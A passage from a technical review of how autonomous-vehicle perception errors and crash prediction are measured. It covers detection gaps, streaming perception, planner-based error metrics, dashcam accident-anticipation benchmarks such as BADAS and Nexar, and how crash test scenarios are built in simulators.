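These were hand-made errors, and the relation between gap length and collisions comes from a single kind of scenario. A newer simulation by Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, adds figures for shorter gaps. Its vehicle had adaptive cruise control and an automatic emergency brake, both governed by simple rules. With normal perception, motorway following produced no collisions. When the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of motorway runs ended in one. (The similarity to the 0.43 seconds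 in the pedestrian example is a coincidence, because the limit depends on speed and distance.)

The cause was partly a flaw in the controller. When the car ahead reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, so braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A controller that kept a record of the car would have braked sooner.

Brief phantoms (detections of nonexistent objects) also triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and nearly three-quarters of the phantoms responsible lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. But at ten frames a second, waiting for the third frame also delays braking for real objects by 0.2 seconds, almost half the maximum tolerable delay in the pedestrian example.

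A more promising remedy was to slow down whenever detections became unstable. This reduced collisions after missed detections from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened journeys by 6.8%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because Ganiuly and colleagues injected errors that imitate deliberate attacks on lidar, and ordinary missed detections may not occur at such dangerous moments. Their baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. The emergency brake acts when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and it acted in 6.1% of normal runs. Yet the lowest time to collision in any of those runs was 1.6 seconds. Both figures can be correct only if the controller's estimate was sometimes well below the real value.

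### Correct but late

A detector also takes time to process each frame, and the scene changes in the meantime. Streaming perception, a term from a 2020 paper by Mengtian Li, Yu-Xiong Wang and Deva Ramanan, means evaluating a detector with this delay included. The evaluator compares the latest output available at a given moment with the scene at that moment. An ordinary benchmark ignores the delay and compares each output with the frame it came from.

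If a cyclist crosses the road at 5 m/s and the detector takes 0.2 seconds to produce a box, the cyclist has moved a metre by the time the box is ready. The box gets full credit under an ordinary score, but under a streaming score with a half-metre tolerance it counts as a false alarm and the cyclist as a miss. Tracking software can often correct for this by moving the box forward at the cyclist's estimated speed, but not for someone who has only just come into view, because there are no earlier detections from which to estimate a speed.

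Delay can make the more accurate of two detectors the less safe one. In the pedestrian example, replacing a detector that takes 0.1 seconds with a more accurate one that takes 0.3 reduces the 6-metre margin to 3 metres. The longest miss that does not cause a collision falls from 0.43 to 0.23 seconds. If the slower detector must also finish one frame before starting the next, it processes only about three frames a second, so missing a single frame is enough to cause a collision. It would have to be far more accurate to make up for that.

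### Errors that coincide with danger

A miss causes a crash only if there is something to hit. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, a study from Intel and Mobileye, turn this into a formula:

collision rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

They calculate the product separately for errors that make a scene look safer than it is and for those that make it look more dangerous, and add the two results. They define a dangerous situation as one in which an error of that kind would cause a collision. An error counts as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. For example, if the vehicle needs a 40-metre gap to the car ahead, perceiving a 30-metre gap as 50 metres is relevant, but perceiving a 60-metre gap as 80 metres isn't.

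Oboril and colleagues applied the formula to recordings of traffic on German motorways. Their target was a million hours between collisions, ten times the average interval between severe accidents for a human driver. Meeting it would require a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵, which is less than one relevant error in 100,000 hours if errors are counted per hour, as collisions are.

On these roads, phantom detections mattered much less than missed objects. At 130 km/h, a phantom that caused a full second of emergency braking would lead to a serious collision only if the car behind was following within 20 metres.

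The model's weak point is that the multiplication is valid only if errors and dangerous situations are independent. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the van both makes the pedestrian hard to see and makes the situation dangerous. Suppose a detector makes one relevant error in 1,000 hours and the car spends 1% of its time in dangerous situations. The formula then predicts one collision in 100,000 hours. If errors are ten times as frequent in dangerous situations as on average, the true rate is one in 10,000 hours. Independence is easier to defend for following a car on a motorway, the case the study examined, than for driving on a city street.

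### Letting the planner decide which errors matter

A more direct way to judge an error's relevance is to run the planner with and without it. The planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this with a planner that outputs probabilities for where the vehicle will be at each future moment. The planner runs once on the true objects, giving probabilities P, and once on the detected objects, giving Q. PKL is the sum, over future moments and positions, of

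P × ln(P / Q)

The measure is zero when the error does not change the plan. As a simplified example, suppose that with a pedestrian ahead the planner gives stopping a probability of 90% and driving on 10%. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities swap, the measure is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. If the detector instead misses a car parked across the street and the probabilities shift only to 88% and 12%, the measure is about 0.002.

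Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in plan doesn't show how harmful it is. A phantom traffic cone may send the vehicle on a long but harmless detour. If perception puts a real cone slightly out of place, the path may shift only a little, yet the vehicle may be on course to hit the cone. PKL would score the detour as worse. If two phantom cones stand on either side of the vehicle's path, the vehicle may drive between them exactly as it would have anyway, although the planner now rates that plan as much riskier.

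Their alternative, TIP, looks at how the planner compares its options. It treats the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In their worked example, a vehicle 2 metres wide is driving down the middle of a road 6 metres wide, with a cone ahead. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10 and an emergency stop always has −5. The cone is really at the left edge, 2 to 3 metres from the centre line, so driving on has an expected utility of 0, which is 5 higher than stopping. But perception places the cone 0 to 1 metre left of the centre line, in the vehicle's path, so driving on appears to have an expected utility of −10, which is 5 lower than stopping.

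Perception placed the cone 2 metres from its true position, which was enough to reverse the decision. If it had placed the cone at the right edge of the road, the error would have been 5 metres, but the comparison would not have changed.

Li and Yang treat the perception error as a vector, the difference between the perceived and true probability distributions. They call the component along the difference between the two actions' utilities planning-critical, because it alone can change the planner's preference. The rest of the error is at right angles to this component and is planning-invariant. In the cone example, the planning-critical component makes up a third of the error's squared length. It would be zero for a cone misplaced to the right edge.

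TIP needs a planner with an explicit utility function, and many end-to-end driving models have none. Flaws in the planner also distort both measures. Apollo failed to avoid the pedestrian standing in the road even with perfect perception. If a planner drives on whether or not it knows about a pedestrian, PKL will rate missing that pedestrian as harmless. Li and Yang describe relying solely on the planner as completely unbiased, but that is true only in the sense that nobody has to weight errors by hand.

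### Measuring errors in metres per second

Another approach leaves the planner out and uses only the physics of braking. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate the braking that the vehicle would need in each frame to avoid an object:

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

R is the distance to the object, Δv is the closing speed and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For a real object that the detector misses, the maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value of a during the miss, adjusted for the object's own acceleration and capped at 10 m/s². For a phantom, the false speed reduction (FSR) is the average of a multiplied by how long the phantom lasts.

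In the pedestrian example, a is 4.4 m/s² when the pedestrian is 30 metres away. After a one-second miss, the pedestrian is 15 metres away, a has risen to 10.7 m/s², and MDR is at its cap. The car can brake at only 7 m/s², so MDR correctly indicates a collision.

Kaul and colleagues add a steering measure, lateral evasion acceleration (LEA), the sideways acceleration needed to get around the object in the time available. In one nuScenes scene, the detector missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. MDR reached 10 m/s², the maximum on its scale, while LEA was only about 0.5 m/s², equivalent to a gentle lane change. Which measure reflects the actual danger depends on whether the next lane was free, and neither formula takes lanes into account.

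FSR is better read as a measure of disruption than of danger. A phantom that lasted 24 frames and required mild braking of 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted only 3 frames but required 6.4 m/s², close to emergency braking, scored 9.5 m/s. The first would irritate passengers, but the second could cause a rear-end crash. The score also isn't a literal loss of speed, because the recorded car never reacts to the phantom and the formula counts the same braking again in every frame. The highest score for a single phantom was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

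The recording distorts MDR in the opposite direction. In one case from the Argoverse 2 dataset, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, yet MDR peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s². Both vehicles were slowing to a stop, so the recorded car's driver had evidently noticed the one ahead, but an autonomous vehicle relying on that detector might have kept going.

The measures are still useful for comparing detectors. The following results are for cars in the nuScenes validation set and count each continuous miss or phantom as one error.

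| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Sum of MDR (m/s²) | 7,550 | 8,247 | 9,766 |
| Phantoms | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Sum of FSR (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms required a third less braking in total. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, had by far the fewest phantoms and the most misses. Part of this contrast may come from the confidence cut-off, which was 0.1 for all three even though a confidence of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing for each of them.

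Across detectors and datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because the check they apply before scoring an error is deliberately generous. It tests whether the vehicle and the object could meet within 5 seconds if either accelerated, braked or swerved moderately, and it ignores lanes and kerbs. As a result, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR were not in the vehicle's path, and their median distance to the side was over 20 metres. A stricter check, which moves both vehicles along a single predicted path, reduced the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47. The count of dangerous errors therefore depends far more on this check than on the choice of detector. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find cases worth examining, not to certify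 safety.

### Collisions with objects the vehicle had detected

Work on perception benchmarks is based on the idea that missed objects cause most crashes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few tests of this idea. The team ran four end-to-end driving models, UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, on the nuScenes validation recordings. Each model planned a path for the next 3 seconds. A plan counted as a collision if it came within 1 metre of where another road user actually went, and between 7.4% and 8.1% of plans did. For each of these plans, the team checked whether the model had detected that road user when it made the plan.

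The system had detected the object it hit in 71% (VAD) to 85% (UniAD) of collisions and missed it in 10.6% (UniAD) to 20.7% (VAD). The remainder involved objects that the nuScenes detection benchmark doesn't score, such as debris. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that perfect detection would have prevented at most about a fifth of the collisions. Preventing the rest would have required better forecasts of where road users were going, or better planning.

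Taken at face value, however, this result understates the role of perception errors. An object counted as detected if the model placed its centre within 2 metres of the true position with a confidence of at least 0.2, but the margin that defined a collision was only 1 metre. A model could therefore place a car 1.5 metres too far to the left, plan a path that looked safe, and hit the car even though it counted as detected. The check also covered only a single frame. If the model missed a pedestrian for a second and detected them again just before it planned, the collision still counted as one with a detected object. So did a collision caused by a poor velocity estimate, which is also a perception error.

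Another explanation for UniAD's low share of undetected objects is that the analysis left out 1,369 of its 6,019 frames because UniAD was tracking no vehicle in them. It may have missed everything in those frames. GenAD's share depends on the matching rule, because GenAD labels trucks and buses as cars. If the rule counts those vehicles as undetected, GenAD's share is 32.4%.

The percentages also don't measure how dangerous it is to miss an object. If a model detects 95% of the objects near its path and the other 5% account for 15% of the collisions, an undetected object is more than three times as likely to be involved in a collision as a detected one. These were open-loop plans in ordinary traffic, so no vehicle crashed. Overlapping plans also inflate the counts, since the 376 to 463 collisions per model come from 67 to 115 separate episodes.

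A closed-loop experiment in the same paper gives firmer evidence that planners fail to use information they already have. It used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages hazards in scenes reconstructed from nuScenes recordings. UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs. Xiong and colleagues then added a rule that stopped the car if UniAD's own forecasts put a detected object in the car's planned path. The collision rate fell to 33.3%, so UniAD's own perception and forecasts were enough to avoid almost half of the collisions. A small neural network that also read UniAD's internal signals reduced the rate to 23.7%.

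Every NeuroNCAP run contains a hazard, so the benchmark does not penalize a system that brakes too readily. When limited to one false alarm every two minutes on the ordinary nuScenes recordings, the network missed roughly half of the collision episodes, and even that many false alarms would be intolerable in a real car. The network also relied on UniAD's perception, which made it much less effective when UniAD failed to detect an object. With its threshold set so that 10% of harmless plans raised an alarm, it caught 78.8% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones.

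### Perception guided by the planner

If only a few errors matter, a vehicle could concentrate its computing on avoiding those. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) does this by testing the planner with hypothetical objects. The system first runs a detector on a small, low-resolution version of the camera image, and the planner chooses an action. The system then inserts a hypothetical object at one position after another on the road ahead and records where the object would change that action. It runs the detector at higher resolution only on those parts of the image and on the objects that led to the current action. If the action changes, the process repeats, up to three rounds in total.

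The planner in the main experiments is a braking controller with three options: carry on, slow down if an object requires at least 1 m/s² of braking, or brake hard if it requires at least 3.5 m/s². While the car carries on, the sensitive area is a corridor ahead of it. Once the car is slowing down, the corridor shortens, because only an object close enough to require hard braking would change the car's action. Once the car is braking hard, no other object could change its action, so the area is empty. The system still rechecks the object that caused the braking, in case it is a phantom.

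On recorded driving from three datasets, the system used about a quarter of the pixels and, in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, chose the same action as it would have after processing the whole frame at the higher resolution. Most frames need no braking, so agreement is easy and the harder cases are more informative. Among objects that required braking and that the low-resolution pass had missed, the system found 41% on nuScenes, 51% on Argoverse 2 and 75% on Argoverse-HD. For pedestrians and cyclists alone, it found 24% to 45%. Processing the whole frame did little better on them, at 21% to 48%, so a better choice of where to look would help little unless the detector also improved.

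Pham and colleagues also tested the system in closed-loop simulation, running each of 155 routes from the Bench2Drive driving benchmark three times. Separate software steered the car, and the braking controller acted on what each version of the perception system detected.

| Perception | Preventable collisions in 465 runs | Unnecessary hard braking per run |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolution (320 pixels wide) | 7 | 4.25 |
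| Medium resolution (512) | 8 | 3.90 |
| Higher resolution (960) | 5 | 3.97 |
| Full camera resolution (1,600) | 6 | 4.77 |
| Guided by the planner | 2 | 3.07 |

The guided system braked hard unnecessarily significantly less often than any of the others. The collision counts are too small to support firm conclusions, and only the difference between the guided system and the medium-resolution one was statistically significant. Higher resolution did not reliably lead to fewer collisions, which fits the finding that a vehicle's safety depends on a small part of what it perceives.

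The controller reacts only to objects within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb does not affect where the system looks. The simulation also had no processing delay, because each action took effect in the same step as the image that prompted it. If delay were included, the guided system might do better because its workload is lighter, or worse because it has to run several rounds in succession.

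Pham and colleagues state that the experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety. Their definition of a preventable collision shows why. It excludes side and rear impacts and any collision in which the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 15 m/s, this threshold is 2.9 seconds. A car at that speed would reach a pedestrian who appears 30 metres ahead in 2 seconds, so the collision would count as unpreventable, even though the car could stop in 24 metres if it detected the pedestrian at once.

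## Predicting accidents from recorded video

A vehicle has more time to respond if it detects a developing crash before hard braking becomes necessary. In accident anticipation, a model processes video from a dashboard camera and repeatedly estimates the probability that a crash is coming. The estimate should stay low in ordinary traffic and rise early enough before a crash for someone to act on it.

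The first version of BADAS, developed at the dashcam company Nexar (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, *BADAS*, 2025), is a typical accident-prediction model. It takes 16 frames covering two seconds of video and estimates the chance that the car carrying the camera will soon collide. It repeats the estimate as the two-second window slides forward, and an alarm sounds when the estimate passes a threshold.

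### Scoring accuracy and earliness

Average precision (AP) works as it does for detectors, except that the model ranks video clips instead of boxes. A model that ranks clips at random has an AP about equal to the share of clips that contain a crash. This share is 89% in DoTA and 4% in DAD, in the versions of the two datasets that Goldshmidt's team relabelled. An older model, DSTA, had an AP of 0.92 on DoTA and 0.06 on DAD, both barely better than chance.

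Mean time-to-accident (mTTA) is the time between the first alarm and the accident, averaged over crash clips. Suppose a test has twenty five-second clips, ten normal and ten that end in a crash. One model sounds an alarm two seconds before eight of the crashes, misses the other two and gives one false alarm. A second model sounds an alarm on the first frame of every clip.

| | Crashes caught | Correct alarms | mTTA |
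|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 8 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 2 s |
| Constant alarm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 5 s |

A model that cannot predict accidents can still score best on earliness. DSTA came close to this on the Nexar test clips, which last about ten seconds. It had an mTTA of 9.8 seconds but an AP of 0.53, where guessing would give 0.50. BADAS-1.0 had an mTTA of 3.9 seconds and an AP of 0.91. Ten people with defensive-driving certificates marked when they would have acted in 726 recorded events, and the median was 1.70 seconds before impact. Some of BADAS-1.0's lead over them may therefore also come from alarms that were early by luck.

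Missed crashes can also inflate mTTA if the average covers only the crashes that a model detects in advance. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of BADAS-2.0. The largest model gave advance warning of 91.3% of events, with an average lead of 1.31 seconds, while the smallest gave advance warning of 85.5%, with an average lead of 1.46 seconds. The smallest model appears to warn earlier because it misses more of the crashes that develop late.

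Some studies, including *Predict and Resist* (2025), also average mTTA over every threshold from 0 to 1. This range includes thresholds near zero, at which almost any model raises an alarm immediately.

The Nexar test avoids these problems by fixing how long before the event the prediction is made. In *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025) end each crash clip 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event and ask for one score per clip. They compute AP for each interval and average the three results (mAP).

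Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, instead propose a score that covers the whole video:

separation = (1 − average risk before danger begins + average risk after) / 2

The model PRE-ACT scored 0.724 on a large set of crash videos, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and a model that always gives the same output scores 0.5. Its average output was 0.79 after danger began, but was already 0.34 while the driving was still normal.

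### Where the recordings come from

| Dataset | Size | Source | Label for the start of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 1,750 five-second clips, 620 with crashes | City dashcams | Someone behaves abnormally |
| CCD | 4,500 five-second clips, 1,500 with crashes | Online crash videos; normal driving from another dataset, BDD100K | None originally |
| DADA-2000 | 1,962 clips, all with accidents | Online videos | The other vehicle comes into view |
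| DoTA | 4,990 clips, all with accidents | Online videos | The accident looks inevitable |
| Nexar (2025) | 1,500 clips of about 40 seconds: 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions, 750 normal | Dashcams in US cars | A driver should intervene |

Several of these datasets also label weather and lighting, and DADA-2000 records where drivers look.

Goldshmidt and colleagues checked the older accident-video datasets in 2025 and found that the filming car was not involved in 92% of the accidents they examined in DAD, 44% in DoTA and 40% in DADA-2000. A crash two lanes away can still matter, because a spinning car may cross into the vehicle's path, but it calls for a different response than a crash involving the vehicle itself. After the check, DAD had only 13 usable crashes, so missing one changes a model's score considerably.

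CCD's crash clips and normal clips come from different sources, so a model could score well by learning to recognise the source rather than to predict accidents.

Nexar's cameras save a recording when they sense hard braking or sudden acceleration. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these recordings. The 750 normal clips come from the same pool as the crashes, which makes them a harder test than uneventful driving. Moura and colleagues kept only events in which the front of the car hit, or nearly hit, a car or truck, so the dataset has no side impacts and no crashes or near-crashes with pedestrians or cyclists.

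The long-tail test in *Beyond the Beep* fills some of this gap with 888 nine-second clips in ten groups, including pedestrians, cyclists, animals, fog and snow. Some clips came from running BADAS-1.0 over millions of drives and reviewing those it rated as risky, so hazards it failed to recognise are probably under-represented. Others came from searching for rare conditions by location. On this test, BADAS-2.0 gave early warning of 94% of the pedestrian events but only 79% of those involving animals, which often enter the road suddenly.

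### Current results

The best result on the Nexar test belongs to BADAS-3.0, which Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026), in *BADAS-3.0*, released in November.

| Model | mAP on Nexar |
|---|---|
| BADAS-3.0 | 0.949 |
| BADAS-2.0 | 0.940 |
| PRE-ACT | 0.895 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.889 |
| Winner of the 2025 challenge | 0.885 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned for the task | 0.706 |
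| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.538 |

Gemini and Cosmos-Reason2 are vision-language models, which take images or video as input along with text. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, was only slightly better than guessing.

BADAS has a data advantage over PRE-ACT. BADAS-2.0 was trained on 178,500 labelled videos, most of them private and recorded by the same company's cameras as the test videos, whereas PRE-ACT used public datasets. The headline score is also computed from a single two-second window per clip. When BADAS-3.0 was run with a window sliding along the clips, as it would have to be in a car, its mAP was 0.892.

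Results on MM-AU, a 2024 collection that combines several older datasets with more online video, are much less encouraging. Hicsonmez and colleagues limited the false-alarm rate to 10% and computed a score that is roughly the share of crashes caught within that limit. On the larger part of MM-AU, PRE-ACT scored 0.78 half a second before the crash, 0.47 at one second and 0.20 at 1.5 seconds. The car in the earlier pedestrian example, travelling at 54 km/h, needs about 1.6 seconds' warning to stop before hitting a stationary person. With the shorter warnings that PRE-ACT gives fairly reliably, that car could only reduce the force of the impact.

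BADAS-2.0, by contrast, had an AP of 0.92 at 1.5 seconds on Nexar. The metrics differ, but the choice of clips probably also contributes to the difference in scores. Nexar includes a crash at 1.0 or 1.5 seconds only if its annotators judged the danger recognisable by then, so the test leaves out crashes that nobody could yet have foreseen.

### Questions about crashes

Other benchmarks test vision-language models with questions about crash videos, such as who caused the crash or what would have prevented it. *AccidentBench* (2025) has about 2,000 videos and 6,300 multiple-choice questions, each posed at three levels of difficulty that differ in the number of answer choices, for a total of about 19,000. *CrashSight* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 13,000 questions about 250 crashes filmed by roadside cameras. The eight models tested on it described scenes well but struggled with the order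 and causes of events.

*AUTOPILOT VQA* (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that used more than 600 dashcam clips. About 27% of the clips show collisions and another 27% show no incident. The best of 59 teams answered 66% of the questions correctly. The score counts questions about the weather and questions about who was at fault equally, so it doesn't show how well the winner understood the crashes.

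A model may not need the video to answer a benchmark's questions. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the questions and answer choices from four benchmarks, first without the video and then with 16 frames from it. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Text only | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
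| MM-AU | 20% | 53% | 49% |
| VRU-Accident | 25% | 47% | 63% |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25% | 31% | 43% |
| AccidentBench | 25% | 30% | 33% |

On MM-AU, the models were more accurate without the video than with it. Giving one of them more frames, up to 256, lowered its accuracy further. The wording of the answers partly explains this, since one stock phrase is the correct answer to 234 of the 2,453 questions. Korkut and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer confidently from text alone and those where the video didn't help. On the 836 that remained, video raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for a model they hadn't used to select the questions. All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of the video. The 53% accuracy without video would still make it hard to treat an MM-AU score as a measure of perception.

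### Which object is the risk

Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *RiskBench* to test whether an algorithm can identify the object that poses the risk, because a planner can't determine what to avoid from an alarm alone. They asked pairs of people to drive scripted encounters in the CARLA simulator, one as the ego vehicle and the other as the hazard. They then replayed these encounters with different weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, and added scenarios with obstacles and uneventful driving, producing 6,916 scenarios in total.

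To check whether the algorithm's answer is useful, the evaluation hides every object from a planner except the ones the algorithm flagged. The planner should still avoid the real hazard if the algorithm flagged it, but may drive straight into it if the algorithm flagged a harmless parked car instead. The collision rates below are for scenarios in which the ego vehicle has to yield to someone and scenarios in which it has to get around an obstacle.

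| What the planner can see | Collisions when yielding | Collisions with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 0% |
| Only the true hazard | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Everything within 10 metres | 6.2% | 26.4% |
| A randomly chosen object | 7.7% | 48.1% |
| Objects flagged by DSA | 0.8% | 38.5% |
| Objects flagged by QCNet | 10.0% | 57.2% |

QCNet predicts where road users will go, and the test flags anyone whose path overlaps with the ego vehicle's. DSA, an anticipation model from the same 2016 paper as DAD, works from video. In the yielding scenarios, QCNet had a recall of 57% and DSA only 20%, yet the planner crashed far more often with QCNet. Kung and colleagues explain that path prediction often flags a hazard only once it is close, whereas DSA flags it earlier, though intermittently. The timing of the information matters more than its frequency, as in the experiments with gaps in perception.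 For obstacles, the crude 10-metre rule beat all eight learned or predictive algorithms in the study.

Kung and colleagues also report an influenced ratio, which compares how close the ego vehicle comes to the hazard with and without the hidden objects:

influenced ratio = |distance with everything visible − distance with only flagged objects visible| / distance with everything visible

The ratio is 0.75 whether the closest distance shrinks from 4 metres to 1 or grows from 4 metres to 7, though the larger distance is presumably safer. The collision rate is therefore easier to interpret.

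RiskBench gives the video-based algorithms the true positions of objects over time, so good results depend on accurate tracking. Its driving test also leaves out the 375 test scenarios that end in a collision, because the planner could not handle them.

### What the recordings leave out

Tests on recorded video are open-loop, so an alarm two seconds before a crash gets credit even if braking at that point would have caused a different crash. The recordings also include the human driver's reactions. In a near-collision, the driver may already be braking by the time the clip ends, so a model could learn to recognise the jolt of the brakes instead of the hazard. An autonomous vehicle would have no human driver to provide that cue.

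DCA-Bench, which the BADAS-3.0 team built from 100 Nexar incidents, requires a planned path instead of an alarm. One clip of each incident stops at the last moment when the driver could have avoided the event. The planned path must stay clear of other road users for 4 seconds without impossible braking or a large swerve. A second clip, from before the hazard came into view, tests for needless reactions. Always braking hard avoids 98 of the 100 incidents but fails 93% of the hazard-free clips. BADAS-3.0 passed both halves of the test in 39% of cases and the other planners in at most 18%, although most of those were designed for several cameras and were given only one. DCA-Bench is still open-loop, so the planned path is never actually driven.

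The start of danger is a human judgement, and datasets define it differently. Suppose a car comes into view five seconds before impact, drifts out of its lane at two seconds and makes a crash inevitable at one. An alarm three seconds before impact is late by DADA-2000's definition but premature by those of DAD and DoTA. Annotators disagree even when they share a definition, so Nexar uses the second-latest of its ten annotators' times. The separation score also depends on such labels, which Hicsonmez and colleagues themselves describe as subjective.

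Crashes and near misses are also far more common in these datasets than in real driving. BADAS-2.0 gave false alarms on 4.6% of Nexar's normal clips. If it also caught 90% of the dangerous ones, about 95% of its alarms would be correct in a balanced test, where half the clips are dangerous. If only one clip in 10,000 were dangerous, about one alarm in 500 would be correct. The real figure should be better, because ordinary driving is easier to classify than Nexar's hard-braking clips, but a balanced test cannot show how much better. DoTA and DADA-2000 have no normal clips, so Goldshmidt's team had to make some from the opening seconds of crash videos.

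Finally, the videos come from cameras and drivers other than those of the vehicle under test. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) notes that DAD shows subtropical cities without snow, while CCD shows mainly open roads in temperate climates. When Hicsonmez and colleagues trained PRE-ACT on MM-AU videos and tested it on Nexar, its average score at a limited false-alarm rate was 0.36, compared with about 0.51 after training on Nexar. The drop is nearly 30%, though they call it slight. A new camera can also distort a model's speed estimates. On footage from Waymo's cameras, BADAS-3.0 estimated speeds at about three-quarters of their true value. An autonomous vehicle with several cameras and lidar would also avoid some of the crashes that human drivers have, and might have others that no dashcam has recorded.

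The main argument for these datasets is that their crashes are real. nuScenes contains routine driving, and most simulated crashes depend on assumptions about how people behave in an emergency. Real footage shows drivers who brake too late, swerve into a third car or don't react at all. It can also improve simulations. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used about 144 crash scenarios from surveillance video to make simulated road users behave more realistically, and driving models trained against these road users succeeded 9.2% more often on average.

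## How accident-prone test scenarios are built and selected

Researchers need a simulated scenario to find out whether an autonomous vehicle would have avoided a crash, because a dashcam recording of the crash cannot show this. The scenario specifies the road, where everyone starts and what the other road users do. They take these specifications from categories of common crashes, reports of individual crashes, regulators' test lists, or programs that search for ways to make the autonomous vehicle crash. The source largely determines the collision rate and what researchers can conclude from it.

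### Crash categories, crash reports and test lists

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) starts from eight typical pre-crash situations listed by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), such as a car running a red light or an oncoming car during a left turn. It places each situation on ten routes in the CARLA simulator and uses four programs to fill in the details. One program sets where a cyclist starts, for example, and another alters the paths of nearby cars. The team tested four driving agents, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), on the resulting 3,140 scenarios and kept the 2,352 in which at least two agents crashed.

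They then scored the same four kinds of agent on the scenarios they had kept, which nearly guaranteed an average collision rate of at least 50%. Three of the agents, trained with the algorithms PPO, TD3 and SAC, collided in 60%, 78% and 83% of scenarios. Li and colleagues later ran agents of these three kinds through the same eight situations, on four routes each, as part of their testing framework SSAD. There, PPO collided in 25% of scenarios, TD3 in 75% and SAC in 63%. The agents may not have been identical, but PPO's drop from 60% to 25% suggests that the choice of scenarios strongly affects collision rates.

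Comparisons between agents are more informative than the rates themselves. The SAC agent had the best overall score of the four in ordinary driving (0.83) but the worst in the dangerous scenarios (0.50), on a scale that combines ten measures.

*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) is designed to restore the details of real crashes that categories leave out. It reads an NHTSA crash report, downloads the road layout at the reported coordinates from OpenStreetMap and converts it for CARLA. Reports rarely give the vehicles' positions in the seconds before impact, so a language model estimates them from the reported speeds, angles and manoeuvres. The program rejects any position that is off the road or faces the wrong way, and prompts the model again. It then drives both vehicles towards the crash site. A reconstruction passes if the vehicles collide within 5 metres of the reported location, make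 the reported turns, and hit each other within 60 degrees of the reported points of impact.

Of 100 randomly chosen reports, 35 failed at the map stage, about half of them because the converter cannot handle overpasses or tunnels. Another 13 produced no collision in the simulator, which left 52 scenarios. Head-on crashes account for 23 of these and rear-end crashes for only 3. The reports come from a register of fatal crashes, which probably explains the mix, since rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal. All 52 scenarios involve exactly two vehicles and no pedestrians or cyclists.

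A developer who uses TRACE replaces one of the two vehicles with the ego vehicle, and this choice can determine whether the crash still happens. If the ego vehicle replaces the car that drifted across the centre line, it avoids the crash by keeping to its lane, but if it replaces the other car, it may be unable to avoid it. The ego vehicle may also drive more slowly than the original car and reach the crash site after the other vehicle has passed.

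Regulators' test lists are less realistic, but their results are easier to compare across vehicles. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) lists six groups of tests in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping: lane keeping, a blocked lane, following another vehicle, cut-ins, cut-outs and field of view. The technical service that carries out the approval tests picks the exact speeds and distances. For *Safety2Drive* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues reviewed the standard ISO 34504 and the European and Chinese crash-rating programmes and wrote 70 test items for CARLA by hand. In one, a faster car overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in ahead of it, and immediately swerves out again to avoid the car in front.

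The team tested four driving systems on eight of the 70 items. LMDrive, which uses a language model, had the highest average driving score and no infractions. But it completed only 2% of the route in the pedestrian-crossing and cut-in tests, so it probably stopped before reaching the hazard. The items are also fixed and public, like those in the benchmarks NeuroNCAP and Bench2Drive, so developers can tune their systems to pass them.

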